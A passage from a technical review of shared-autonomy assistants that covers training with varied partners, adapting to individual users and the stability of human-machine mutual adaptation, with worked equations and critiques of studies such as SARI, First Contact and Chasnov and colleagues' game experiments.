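The average of $D$ can hide duplicates, so Zhang and colleagues also report the value for the most similar pair. One earlier method's partners averaged 0.34 across the five kitchens, compared with 0.30 for Zhang and colleagues' set, but two of them were almost identical in one kitchen, with a $D$ of 0.005. The set with the highest average, 0.43, produced an agent that did worse with people than the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' set. $D$ is better for removing duplicates than for ranking sets, because partners can move differently while following the same strategy.

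The right number of training partners depends on how different they are. Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with one to eight distinct partners. With one or two, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The worst score rose sharply with three training partners, and the average score improved little beyond four. Strouse and colleagues needed about 32 self-play agents, probably because random starting weights often lead to similar play. A designer can keep adding partners until the score with the worst test partner stops improving.

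### Signs that the set is too narrow

Jha and colleagues warn that agents from separate training runs may score well in cross-play because they have all adopted the same convention, such as always going clockwise, without being able to adapt to anyone else. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 partners of varied style and skill and tests with a separate group made by the same procedure. This shows whether the agent has memorized its training partners, but any style that the procedure never produces will be missing from both groups, so at least some test partners should come from a different method.

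The test partners also need to be kept out of training. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, keep their human-like Hanabi players on a server, so developers can test their agents with these players but can't train with them.

An assistant's score with its worst partner often shows most clearly what it failed to learn. In Teiletche and colleagues' cooking tests, the self-play and fictitious co-play agents scored zero with their worst partner. Nearly all their training partners had fetched onions, so the agents had never needed to, and with the test partners they put no onions in the pot. An assistant trained with simulated pilots who always line the drone up themselves could likewise fail to learn to turn it. Listing what the assistant never does with any test partner is a quick way to find such gaps. Teiletche and colleagues' own agents had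 the highest worst-partner score, but it varied so much between training runs that one good run is weak evidence. They did not test the agents with people.

More data from a narrow set of partners doesn't help. In Liang and colleagues' two-soup kitchen, the partners trained with one method never used tomatoes. The generative model trained on their games never did either, and agents trained with them played poorly with people.

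Some partners also change strategy midway. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that could not revise its first estimate of its partner's strategy lost reward when a different partner took over halfway through the game. A set of pilots who each keep one strategy for a whole flight won't reveal this weakness. The next section covers the separate step of adapting the assistant to one person during use.

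Recordings of real pilots provide the most direct check on whether the set of simulated pilots is broad enough. For each person, the designer finds the simulated pilot that best predicts their commands. If none predicts them well, the set has a gap. The comparison should focus on the moments when the command changes. Otherwise, a simulated pilot that does nothing could look like a good match for anyone who often holds the stick still, as the useless clone did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

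## Fitting the assistant to one person during use

Training with varied partners prepares an assistant for new pilots. After a week with the same pilot, it can learn from recordings of that person's flights, which are better evidence of how they approach a platform, how hard they push the stick and which mistakes they repeat. The 2018 Lunar Lander and quadrotor studies used such data to continue training each assistant for its own pilot.

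A designer who wants the assistant to keep learning has to decide what to change, which signal to learn from and how often to update. The designer can change the assistant's policy, a separate model of the person, or only the amount of help. People rarely have time to label their own commands as right or wrong, so most methods learn from the commands themselves and the movements that follow. An assistant that updates several times a second can adapt as a pilot gets tired, but engineers can't check each update before it takes effect, as they can when updates happen between flights.

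### Repeating what the person did before

Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, describe an assistant for robot arms mounted on wheelchairs, whose users repeat the same tasks every day. SARI stands for Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction. It needs no list of goals. The first few times someone opens the fridge, they steer the arm all the way, and the system stores the arm's positions and the joystick commands. Three networks then use these recordings:

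1. An encoder compresses the positions and commands of the current attempt into a few numbers, $z$, which represent the task.
2. A policy takes $z$ and the arm's position $s$, and predicts what the person would command next. This prediction is the assistant's action, $a_r$.
3. A discriminator rates how closely the latest position and command resemble the recordings. Its rating sets $\beta$, the assistant's share of control.

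The arm executes $a = \beta a_r + (1-\beta)a_h$, where $a_h$ is the person's command. Unfamiliar behaviour lowers $\beta$ and so returns control to the person. The encoder and policy train together to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert a_h - \pi_r(s, z)\big\rVert^2$$

over all the recorded attempts. To train the discriminator, the system bends recorded paths at random and uses them as examples of unfamiliar behaviour. Each new attempt joins the data, and the system retrains all three networks between attempts. The amount of help therefore changes from moment to moment, while the policy changes only between attempts.

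In the first user study, ten people taught the arm to reach for a cup and to open a drawer. They did each task nine times, and the system retrained after every three attempts. Once it had learned from six drawer attempts, people used the joystick for significantly less of the task than they did without help ($t(29) = 10.5$, $p < .001$). For two goals it already knew, the assistant saved about as much effort as a standard method that works from a list of goals. When someone tried to open the drawer, the standard method inferred that the target was a notepad beside it, and the arm got stuck between opposing commands.

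Learning the new tasks did not noticeably worsen performance on the old ones. In three reaching tasks, an assistant trained on everything did about as well as one trained only on the task at hand, although a small difference might not show up with only ten participants. In simulations, accuracy held steady up to 20 goals, but performance fell as the number of skills, such as opening a drawer or stabbing a piece of fruit, rose to eight. Different skills pass through the same positions, which makes it harder to infer the task.

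The second study tested whether the assistant gives up control when it should. Ten other people did kitchen tasks with an assistant trained on expert demonstrations. When the task was new to the assistant, SARI returned control to the person, while a rival method kept its share of control near the maximum and slowed people down. Nine of the ten preferred SARI. In a third study, a disabled person who operates robot arms daily tried SARI remotely for an hour, again with expert demonstrations. Only the first study tested learning from the user's own commands.

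Jonnavittula and colleagues capped $\beta$ at 0.6 in the second study so that people could always steer. They also proved a limit on the error that a capped assistant can cause. Suppose it has learned to reach a goal $g$, but the person now wants a nearby goal $g^*$. If both command a speed proportional to the remaining distance, the arm stops where the two commands cancel:

$$\beta(g - s) + (1-\beta)(g^* - s) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |g^* - s| = \beta\,|g^* - g|.$$

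With $\beta = 0.6$ and goals 10 centimetres apart, the arm stops 6 centimetres short. A real person would probably push harder, which the equation does not account for. A goal close to a familiar one causes the most trouble, because a distant goal requires commands that look unfamiliar, which lowers $\beta$.

### Learning an interface without labels

SARI's users already had a joystick that worked. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, start with commands that have no agreed meaning, such as hand gestures. An interface turns each command $x$ into an action, and nobody tells the system which action the person wanted. The method assumes that people give less erratic commands when an interface is easy to use. It scores an interface by the mutual information between the command and the movement that follows:

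$$I\big(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})\big) = H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the person uses a wide variety of commands, and the second is small when the movement reveals which command they gave.

Suppose someone uses left, right, up and down equally often, so the first term is 2 bits. If each command produces a different movement, the score is 2. If left and right both move the cursor left, that movement leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which command the person gave. It occurs half the time, so the score drops to 1.5. An interface that ignores every command scores 0.

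One weakness of the score is that a scrambled interface that turns "up" into "left" can also score 2 bits in this example, because it still gives each command its own movement. Reddy and colleagues derive the score by adding two quantities, and the part that rewards steady commands cancels out of the sum. Yet in their cursor experiment, the measured scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's performance. A network estimates the score from a short recording after only 1,000 small training steps. It may fit steady commands more easily than erratic ones, which could explain the correlation.

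To improve the interface, the system lets the person use one version for ten attempts and estimates that version's score. It then fits a model that predicts the score from the interface's settings and uses it to choose the next version.

Twelve people tested the method by steering a cursor with a mouse while software rotated its direction by an unknown angle. After trying at most 30 versions in under 30 minutes, the method found rotations that let people reach targets much faster than random rotations did. It usually settled on either a normal mouse or an exactly reversed one. People found the reversed mouse fairly easy to work out, but a reversed stick could be disastrous for a pilot in a hurry. Participants agreed more strongly that the system improved over time than they did with random rotations (5.83 out of 7, against 3.33), but they did not feel significantly more in control.

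In a second experiment, a single expert, the paper's first author, played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 episodes the expert usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. This interface had eight adjustable numbers, far fewer than a neural network. The search also has to try poor versions to find good ones, so the trials for a real aircraft would have to take place in a simulator.

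In shared control, higher scores can also go with worse performance, as they did in data from the 2018 Lunar Lander study. The assistant had prevented crashes by overriding commands, so the lander's next movement was only weakly related to what the person had asked for. Comparing each command with the end of the episode instead made higher scores go with better performance, because people who don't crash have more influence over where they land. But Reddy and colleagues chose this longer interval after seeing the true rewards, which the method is supposed to work without.

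### Estimating how far ahead the person reasons

Other methods keep a model of the person and update it many times within a single task. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) uses a level-k model, which describes people by how many rounds of reasoning they do about what the other will do. At the lowest level, the person ignores the assistant. Before use, the software calculates the best assistant for that person, then the best behaviour for a person who expects that assistant, and continues until it has five candidate models of the person. During use, it only has to estimate which candidates fit.

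Every 0.06 seconds, the software simulates where the system would have gone with each candidate at the controls, using the action that the assistant really took. Let $\rho_j$ be the gap between the simulated and measured paths for candidate $j$, added up over the interval. The update is

$$R_j \leftarrow \lambda R_j + \rho_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-\kappa R_j}}{\sum_q e^{-\kappa R_q}},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of candidate $j$, $\kappa$ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly old evidence fades. With $\kappa = 1.2$ and three candidates whose accumulated gaps are 0.5, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 58%, 32% and 10%. The assistant averages the candidates' commands using these probabilities, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the next step.

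Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The simulated people behaved according to mixtures of the same five candidates, so the tests could not show whether real people fit any of them. The estimates moved toward the true mixture, but sometimes slowly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, one simulated person used level 3 in 83% of intervals, but the estimate was only 36% after 60 seconds. In these tests $\lambda$ was 1, so old evidence never faded, and nobody's behaviour changed partway through. A value of 0.98 would limit the memory to roughly the last 50 intervals, or three seconds.

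In the other task, stabilizing an abstract system, the method's total cost was 40.1% lower than that of an assistant that responded only to the most likely candidate, and 27.5% lower than that of one that averaged the ready-made responses. However, the cost includes the assistant's own effort, and the whole reduction came from that effort. The assistant's effort was 79% to 86% lower than in the two alternatives, while the person's was 4% to 8% higher. The published figures also imply that the system stayed slightly further from its target. An engineer who wants to relieve the pilot would have to give the pilot's effort more weight in the cost.

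The method also assumes that the task is known and fixed. If the pilot turned toward a different platform, the software would treat the turn as evidence about how the pilot reasons. A gust of wind would have the same effect, because the simulated paths don't include wind.

### Inferring the person's priorities while the pair works

Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, treats the person and the assistant as players in a differential game. Both act continuously on the same system, and each tries to minimize a quadratic cost function, as in the optimal control model of a pilot. The method repeats three steps.

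1. It estimates how strongly the person reacts to errors. For a single error $x$, it assumes the command $u_h = -kx$ and corrects its estimate of $k$ after each measurement:

$$\hat k \leftarrow \hat k - w\,(u_h + \hat k x).$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the actual and predicted commands. The weight $w$ comes from recursive least squares, a standard method that here counts recent measurements more heavily.

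2. It finds the cost function that would make this reaction the person's best choice, given what the assistant is doing.
3. It recalculates the assistant's own reactions to suit that person, using an overall cost that the designer has set.

The second step matters because people may ease off when the assistant does more, even though they care about the error as much as before. This lowers the estimate of $k$, just as a lapse in attention does. A cost function that accounts for the assistant's behaviour can in principle distinguish the two cases. But Town and colleagues found with their drone that different cost functions can explain the same flying, and Varga notes that the result can then depend on the starting guess.

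In the simulated test, the person controlled a mechanical arm on a road-maintenance vehicle while the assistant steered the vehicle. Halfway through a 120-second run, the simulated person's concern for the arm's error dropped to a hundredth of its earlier value, and $k$ fell from 3.16 to 0.72. An assistant that updated every second increased its help, and the arm's tracking error was about one eleventh of that with a fixed assistant.

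Varga also ran the method in real time with a person using a joystick to control a simulated arm, and shows a period in which tracking improved. The paper does not give the number of participants or any statistics, so the trial shows that the software can run with a person but not how much it helps people in general. The stability check covers the person's estimated reactions and the assistant's new ones together, but it leaves out the person's reaction time, which can make a pair that passes the check oscillate.

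### How learning from use goes wrong

An assistant that learns from its own pilot also affects the data it learns from. Suppose a pilot likes to pass a wall at 3 metres, but the assistant has learned to pass at 1 metre and has 60% of the control. The drone first passes at 1.8 metres. If the system stores each path as the pilot's choice and the assistant copies it, the second pass is at about 2.3 metres and the fifth is at 2.8. An assistant with more authority copies more of its own behaviour, so with 90% of the control, the fifth pass is only at 1.8 metres. If the pilot stops resisting, the assistant never learns the preferred distance.

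SARI avoids the most direct form of this contamination by storing the person's commands but not the assistant's. Jonnavittula and colleagues say that the robot therefore cannot infer a task from its own behaviour. This is slightly overstated, because the recordings also contain the arm's positions, which the assistant helped to determine. If the assistant has pulled the arm toward the fridge, the positions look more like a fridge task, whatever the person wanted.

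Storing only the person's commands creates a different problem when people stop giving them. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) warned of this in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, an earlier report of the same ten-person study. One participant said, "by the end I didn't provide any assistance". Suppose someone commands 10 centimetres a second in three attempts, then lets the assistant do the work in the next three. The stored commands average 5 centimetres a second. If the networks can't tell the two kinds of attempt apart, the assistant learns to move at half speed. If they can, it learns to do nothing when the person gives no commands. The study's nine attempts per task were probably too few for this decline to appear.

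Unusual sessions can also pull the model away from the person's normal behaviour. If a visitor used the controls in two of six recorded sessions, the visitor's habits make up a third of the data. Forgetting old data lets the model recover sooner, but it also gives each unusual moment more weight. Varga's simulation used a forgetting factor of 0.985. The real-time version updates 25 times a second, so the same factor would give it a memory of about 2.7 seconds, and a few seconds of distraction could replace most of what it had learned about the person.

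### Precautions and the evidence for them

| Problem | Precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant copies its own movements | Store the person's raw commands separately | Part of SARI, but nobody compared it with storing the blended motion |
| A person who lets go teaches the assistant to stop | Keep an attempt only if the person made corrections | Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest it but did not test it |
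| The assistant helps with the wrong task | Return control when behaviour is unfamiliar, and cap the assistant's share | Returning control worked with ten people; nobody compared different caps with people |
| New tasks displace old ones | Keep the old recordings in the training data | No significant loss in three reaching tasks with ten people |
| A few odd sessions change the policy | Limit the size of each update | Related user studies, described below, but no direct test with odd sessions |
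| New settings make the pair unstable | Check stability before using them | One simulation, which left out reaction time |
| An update makes the assistant worse | Keep a fixed version to return to | Not tested in any of these studies |

Keeping only corrected attempts may discard evidence that the assistant was right, since a person who makes no corrections may be satisfied. It would also fill the data with difficult moments. A less strict rule would keep the whole attempt for reference but train only on the stretches with input from the person. This version is also untested.

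*Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) provides the closest evidence on limiting updates. Its assistant updates its policy after every interaction, using a procedure designed to retain what it has already learned. In user studies on tasks such as pouring cereal, it did better than both unassisted control and a fixed assistant. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes this kind of approach as training on simulated movements first, then refining the policy through real use. The results support small, frequent updates from a sound starting point, but they come from cooperative users controlling a robot arm over a few trials.

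One simple way to limit an update is to add a penalty for moving away from the fixed version:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \mu\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\theta_0$ for the fixed version's weights, $L_{\text{new}}$ for the error on the new recordings, and $\mu$ for the strength of the penalty. A small change in the weights can change the output a lot, so the engineer should also run both versions on a set of saved situations. If their commands differ by more than a chosen share of the stick's range, a person should review the update before anyone flies with it.

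None of the four methods has been used to fly an aircraft. A drone keeps drifting when the commands stop, unlike SARI's arm, so returning control at a bad moment could cause a crash. NASA's F/A-18 also showed that a setting that changes in flight can quickly become dangerous. A more cautious approach for a drone is to change the policy only between flights and let the assistant adjust the amount of help during a flight, slowly and within fixed limits.

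The fixed version also helps measure progress. When results improve over several weeks, the pilot may simply have become better at flying, as happened with Pilot A and the damaged NF-15B. If the pilot alternates between the fixed and updated versions without being told which is which, the engineer can see how much of the improvement comes from the assistant. The comparison is still imperfect because the pilot has by then adapted to the updated version.

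## When person and assistant adapt to each other

Two learners can make an error grow even when either alone would remove it. Suppose a drone drifts right at 10 centimetres a second when nobody touches the stick. After each flight, the pilot changes how much left stick to hold, and the assistant changes how much leftward correction to add. Each overcorrects slightly, removing 110% of the remaining drift. If only one of them learned, the drift would go from 10 to −1 (leftward) to 0.1, switching direction and shrinking by 90% each time. When both correct after the same flight, they remove 220% of the drift. It then goes from 10 to −12 to 14.4, and keeps switching direction and growing by 20% after each flight.

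If the pilot removes a share $k_p$ of the error $e$ and the assistant removes a share $k_a$, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1 - k_p - k_a)\,e_n,$$

and the error shrinks only if $k_p + k_a$ lies between 0 and 2. A pilot with $k_p = 1.1$ leaves the assistant room for anything below 0.9. At $k_a = 0.4$, the drift halves after each flight. Taking turns also works. Even the two overcorrecting learners cut the drift to a hundredth of its size after one correction each.

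Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden describe the general problem in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*. When a single learner settles on a choice, no small change would improve it. This is not guaranteed when each learner's results depend on what the other does.

### Where two learners settle

In the drift example, the pilot and the assistant have the same goal. In other cases their goals often differ slightly, as when the pilot wants to arrive quickly and the assistant's reward favours gentle flight. Game theory describes the behaviour such a pair may settle into when each side tries to optimize its own objective.

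In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its own cost by changing its action alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, chooses its action knowing that the other, the follower, will give its best reply. The leader never does worse than at the Nash equilibrium, because it could choose its Nash action and receive the Nash reply. In an equilibrium of consistent conjectures, each side correctly predicts how the other's action will change in response to a change in its own, and chooses its best action given that prediction.

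Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people playing against a learning machine end up at these points. The paper later appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Participants, recruited online, moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to set a number $h$ between −1 and 1. The machine set a number $m$, which they couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the person's cost, and the only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The two costs were

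$$c_H = \tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac13 hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

For a fixed $m$, the person's cost is lowest at $h = m/3 - 2/15$. For a fixed $h$, the machine's cost is lowest at $m = h$. Both conditions hold only at $h = m = -0.2$, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the person leads, the machine responds with $m = h$, so the person's cost becomes $0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$, which is lowest at $h = 0.2$. The last two columns come from putting each pair of actions into the cost functions.

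| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the person | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Best for the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three machines, sixty people

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with 20 different people in each. In the first, the machine moved its action a little way toward its best reply at every step:

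$$m \leftarrow m - \eta\,(m - h).$$

They tried seven values of the adaptation rate $\eta$, from 0 to 1, in 40-second trials. At 60 steps a second, a machine with $\eta = 0.003$ takes about 5.5 seconds to close 63% of the gap between $m$ and $h$. At $\eta = 0.3$ it takes about a twentieth of a second, and at $\eta = 1$ it copies the person immediately.

With the slowest machines, people's typical actions were close to the Nash equilibrium. With the fastest, they were close to the outcome in which the person leads, where the person's cost is much lower. The difference comes from the cost function. When both actions are at −0.2, the person's cost is 0.144. If the person moves to 0.2 and the machine has not yet followed, the cost rises to 0.224, and most people would turn back. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.080, so people can discover how the machine responds.

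In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule, $m = Lh + \ell$, and adjusted the rule between trials. Trials came in pairs with slightly different values of the constant $\ell$. The change in the person's action divided by the change in the machine's gave an estimate, $r$, of how the person responds. The machine then adopted the slope that would be best if that response stayed the same:

$$L = \frac{1 - 2r}{1 - r}.$$

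In theory, a person facing $L = 1$ responds with $r = -0.2$, so the machine raises its slope to 1.17. The person's best response to the steeper rule is about −0.35, so the machine raises the slope again, and the two approach consistent conjectures at $L \approx 1.35$ and $r \approx -0.54$. After ten rounds, the slopes had moved significantly in this direction, and the actions had too, but not significantly.

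This outcome is good for the person but bad for the machine, whose cost is more than twice as high at the end point as at the start. Each new slope was the best answer to the person's last response, but people then responded to the new slope. An assistant that repeatedly refits a model of its pilot and optimizes against the latest fit could also end up doing worse by its own measure.

In the third experiment, the machine made no model of the person. It used the rule $m = Lh$, tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own cost in the two, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered it. The person's best action under this rule is

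$$h = \frac{\tfrac{22}{75}L - \tfrac{2}{15}}{1 + \tfrac{7}{15}L^2 - \tfrac23 L}.$$

At $L = 1$ this gives $h = 0.2$. At $L = 0.8$ it gives $h = 0.13$, which cuts the machine's cost from 0.020 to 0.009 and raises the person's from 0.080 to 0.089. At $L = 5/11$ the numerator is zero, so the person does best at $h = 0$, where the machine's cost is also lowest.

Over ten rounds, people's actions moved close to zero, and the machine's final costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although its slopes had not quite reached 5/11. The participants kept the bar as low as the machine's rule allowed, but the machine had changed the rule so that their best action also kept the machine's own cost low. It did this without any information about their cost function.

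### How far the result has been repeated

Chasnov and colleagues also report versions of the experiments with other starting points and cost functions. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory at the University of Washington, is the closest repetition. Thirty people played each of three larger versions of the game, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. When the machine adapted faster, the outcome again moved from the Nash equilibrium toward the one in which the person leads, and people's costs fell.

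They then showed another 30 people a grid of shaded dots instead of a single cost. The dots showed what the cost would be at nearby positions. This extra information moved the outcomes back toward the Nash equilibrium, and at a moderate adaptation rate it raised people's costs. The grid was correct only if the machine stayed where it was, so people who followed it toward the lighter dots made the same error as someone facing a slow machine. A display that shows a pilot where the drone would go if the assistant did nothing further could mislead in the same way.

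Independent evidence is less direct. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people played physical versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and mostly settled on Nash solutions. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution instead. The wrist-robot study *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* alternated assisted and unassisted trials with 20 people. For one participant, whom the researchers present as typical, the robot's estimate of the person's cost function levelled off after about 20 seconds.

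These games predict where a pair will settle, if it settles. Like the cooking games, they have no momentum or lag, so they are of little use for predicting whether an aircraft would oscillate before the pair settled. The adaptive pilot equations described earlier cover oscillation, but they assume a shared aim. The experimenters also gave each person a score to minimize and displayed it continuously. That made the predictions testable, but a pilot has no such display and may weigh speed against comfort differently as the flight goes on.

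### A person who may or may not follow

A pilot choosing between two landing pads can't shift gradually from one to the other. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) model this kind of choice with a robot arm. They assume that people react only to the robot's last few actions. If the robot appears to be heading for a different goal, the person switches to that goal with probability $q$, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. The robot has to estimate both $q$ and the person's current goal from the joystick input.

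The reward in their experiment was 11 for reaching the goal that the robot treated as better and 10 for reaching the other. Each step on which the robot and the person disagreed reduced the reward by 0.32, or by less if the robot's goal was still unclear to the person. Without this penalty, the robot would always go to the 11-point goal, because in this task the joystick only supplies information and the robot makes every movement.

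A simplified version of the calculation shows how the penalty works. One more step toward the robot's goal carries a penalty of 0.32 points and has a probability $q$ of gaining 1 point, so it is worth taking if $q$ is above 0.32. Suppose the robot begins by treating five values of $q$ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) as equally likely. Its average estimate is 0.5, so it moves toward its own goal. If the person clearly refuses to follow, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by $1 - q$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The average drops to 0.25, which is below 0.32, so the robot should now go where the person is pointing.

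Fifty-one people used the arm to clear two bottles off a table, three times each. Each person first chose which bottle to take, and the researchers then set the robot's reward to favor the other one. In one group the robot always went to the bottle its reward favored, in another it always helped with the person's choice, and in a third it estimated $q$ and adapted.

Of the 16 people with the adapting robot, 12 went to the robot's bottle in at least one trial, and 9 did so in the last trial. Of the 17 people whose robot always helped, 15 took their original bottle every time. Team reward was significantly higher with the adapting robot than with the robot that always helped ($p = .001$), but lower than with the robot that ignored the joystick ($p < .001$).

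People gave the adapting robot an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5. They trusted it significantly more than the robot that ignored them ($p = .010$) and rated working with it more highly ($p = .017$). Neither rating differed significantly between the adapting robot and the helpful one. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that a robot can guide people while keeping their trust.

The trust result needs some caution. Each group had about 17 people, so a moderate loss of trust could go unnoticed. The researchers also told the two groups with responsive robots beforehand that the robot might not follow their inputs. They don't mention warning the group whose robot always ignored their inputs, and if that group wasn't warned, this could explain some of its distrust.

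A more basic limitation is that the robot's bottle was better only by assumption. Nikolaidis and colleagues intended it to stand for a bottle that was lighter or easier to grasp, but the two bottles were placed symmetrically and nothing went wrong with the one people had chosen. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can change people's choices, but not that the people benefited.

### A user and a decoder learning together

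Mutual adaptation has been a problem in brain-computer interfaces for decades. A decoder turns brain signals into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. The user learns to produce signals that the decoder handles well, while engineers or software refit the decoder to the user.

In this invented example, the user produces a signal $g$ times the intended movement and the decoder multiplies it by $d$, so the cursor moves correctly when $gd = 1$. If $gd$ is 0.5, the cursor moves half as far as it should. If the user doubles $g$ and the decoder doubles $d$ at the same time, $gd$ becomes 2. If both then halve, $gd$ returns to 0.5. This cycle can repeat forever, although either of them adjusting alone would have corrected the error in one step.

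Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, simulated a full version in which the user follows a target $x$ moving through space. Leaving out noise and the electrodes, the neural signal $u$ and the decoded position $\hat x$ are

$$u_t = A x_t + B\hat x_{t-1}, \qquad \hat x_t = F u_t + G\hat x_{t-1}.$$

The simulated user chooses $A$ and $B$ to keep the error small without too much neural activity. The decoder chooses $F$ and $G$ to estimate the target as accurately as possible. When the two took turns choosing and each had perfect information about the other, the error fell quickly and then levelled off at a value that depended somewhat on the user's starting signals. Any point where the two settle is a Nash equilibrium, and there may be several, some better than others.

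Merel and colleagues then had the decoder predict how the user would respond to its next update and fit itself to the predicted user. Looking one step ahead could speed up learning, especially when the simulated user was uncertain about the decoder and expected it to change. Looking further ahead was no better and was sometimes worse than not looking ahead at all. All the users were simulated. Merel, Pianto and colleagues later treated the user's signals and the decoder as parts of one optimization problem in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2015).

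Experiments with people came later and used muscle signals, which can be recorded without surgery. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, recorded forearm muscle signals while people steered a cursor to follow a moving target and the decoder kept learning. Tracking improved regardless of the initial decoder. The decoder's learning rate affected how well people tracked the target, and an unsuitable rate could disrupt the joint learning. Penalizing the decoder's effort changed users' effort but not their tracking performance.

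The invented example suggests how that could happen. Many pairs satisfy $gd = 1$. A decoder with a penalty on large gains might settle at $d = 0.5$, which requires $g = 2$. Without the penalty, it might settle at $d = 2$, which requires $g = 0.5$. The cursor moves equally well in both cases, but the first user works four times as hard. An assistant's setting can likewise move work from the machine to the pilot without changing the flight path.

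The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, the team sees it as a principled alternative to designing interfaces by trial and error. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts the results for the user and decoder together but disputes what they reveal about the user. The researchers estimated the user's behaviour by fitting a straight line relating the task to the muscle signals. Changing the decoder also changes which situations arise, which can alter the fitted line even if the user hasn't changed.

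For example, a pilot might always push with a force equal to the square of the error. With a poor assistant, the errors are around 3 centimetres and the pilot pushes with 9 units of force, or 3 per centimetre. With a better assistant, the errors are around 1 centimetre and the pilot pushes with 1 unit per centimetre. An engineer comparing the two figures could think the pilot had learned to fly more gently, even though the pilot's rule had not changed. Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder, so that the user's responses to them can be distinguished from the effects of a changing situation. Longer trials with fewer restarts of the decoder would also help. This objection applies less to Chasnov and colleagues' games, because the experimenters set the person's cost function and could calculate the predicted actions beforehand.

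*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of interfaces that decode speech, similarly concludes that mutual adaptation can speed up learning but can also create unstable loops and make it hard to tell where an improvement came from. It adds that the most accurate decoder on recorded data may not be the best one to use, since people also need a decoder that is stable and easy to learn.

### Setting the pace of learning

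An assistant can react quickly to a command, or it can quickly change how it reacts, and these affect the pilot differently. The machine that worked best for people in the first of Chasnov and colleagues' experiments reacted immediately, but always by the same rule, $m = h$. People could learn the rule because it did not change. NASA's finding that controllers should adapt quickly to a damaged aircraft fits this pattern, as long as the controllers settle on the right values, because the pilot then gets a predictable aircraft back sooner. A sensible starting point is therefore an assistant that reacts quickly but changes its policy slowly.

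How slowly the assistant should adapt depends on the fastest learner among the pilots. The two-corrector equation gives a rough limit. The designer can hold the assistant fixed, introduce a small known disturbance such as a constant drift, and measure what share of it each pilot removes from one flight to the next. If the quickest pilot removes 110%, then by this equation an assistant that removes 40% is safe and one that removes 90% is at the limit. The equation covers only a single error, and a real pilot and assistant will be more complicated, so it makes sense to begin well below the limit.

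Taking turns is safer than adjusting both rates, but the designer can't make the pilot stop learning while the assistant updates. The designer can keep the assistant fixed for a block of flights, wait until the pilot's stick movements stop changing, and then update the assistant once. The length of the block depends on the task. In a later study, described below, Isa and colleagues used 10-second trials when people controlled one number and 25-second trials when they controlled two, because people found the larger problem harder. Learning to fly a drone with a new assistant will take much longer.

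Permanently freezing the assistant gives the pilot a stable tool but also locks in any early mistakes. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) describes this problem for decoders of brain signals. Engineers train the first decoder on a beginner's imperfect signals, and a poor decoder then gives the beginner poor feedback to learn from. The paper's method retrains the decoder with more weight on the user's better signals. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that, under mild assumptions, learning on both sides can outperform learning with a fixed decoder, though this doesn't guarantee an improvement for a given pilot. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant learn during early training flights and freeze it before the pilot relies on it for difficult ones.

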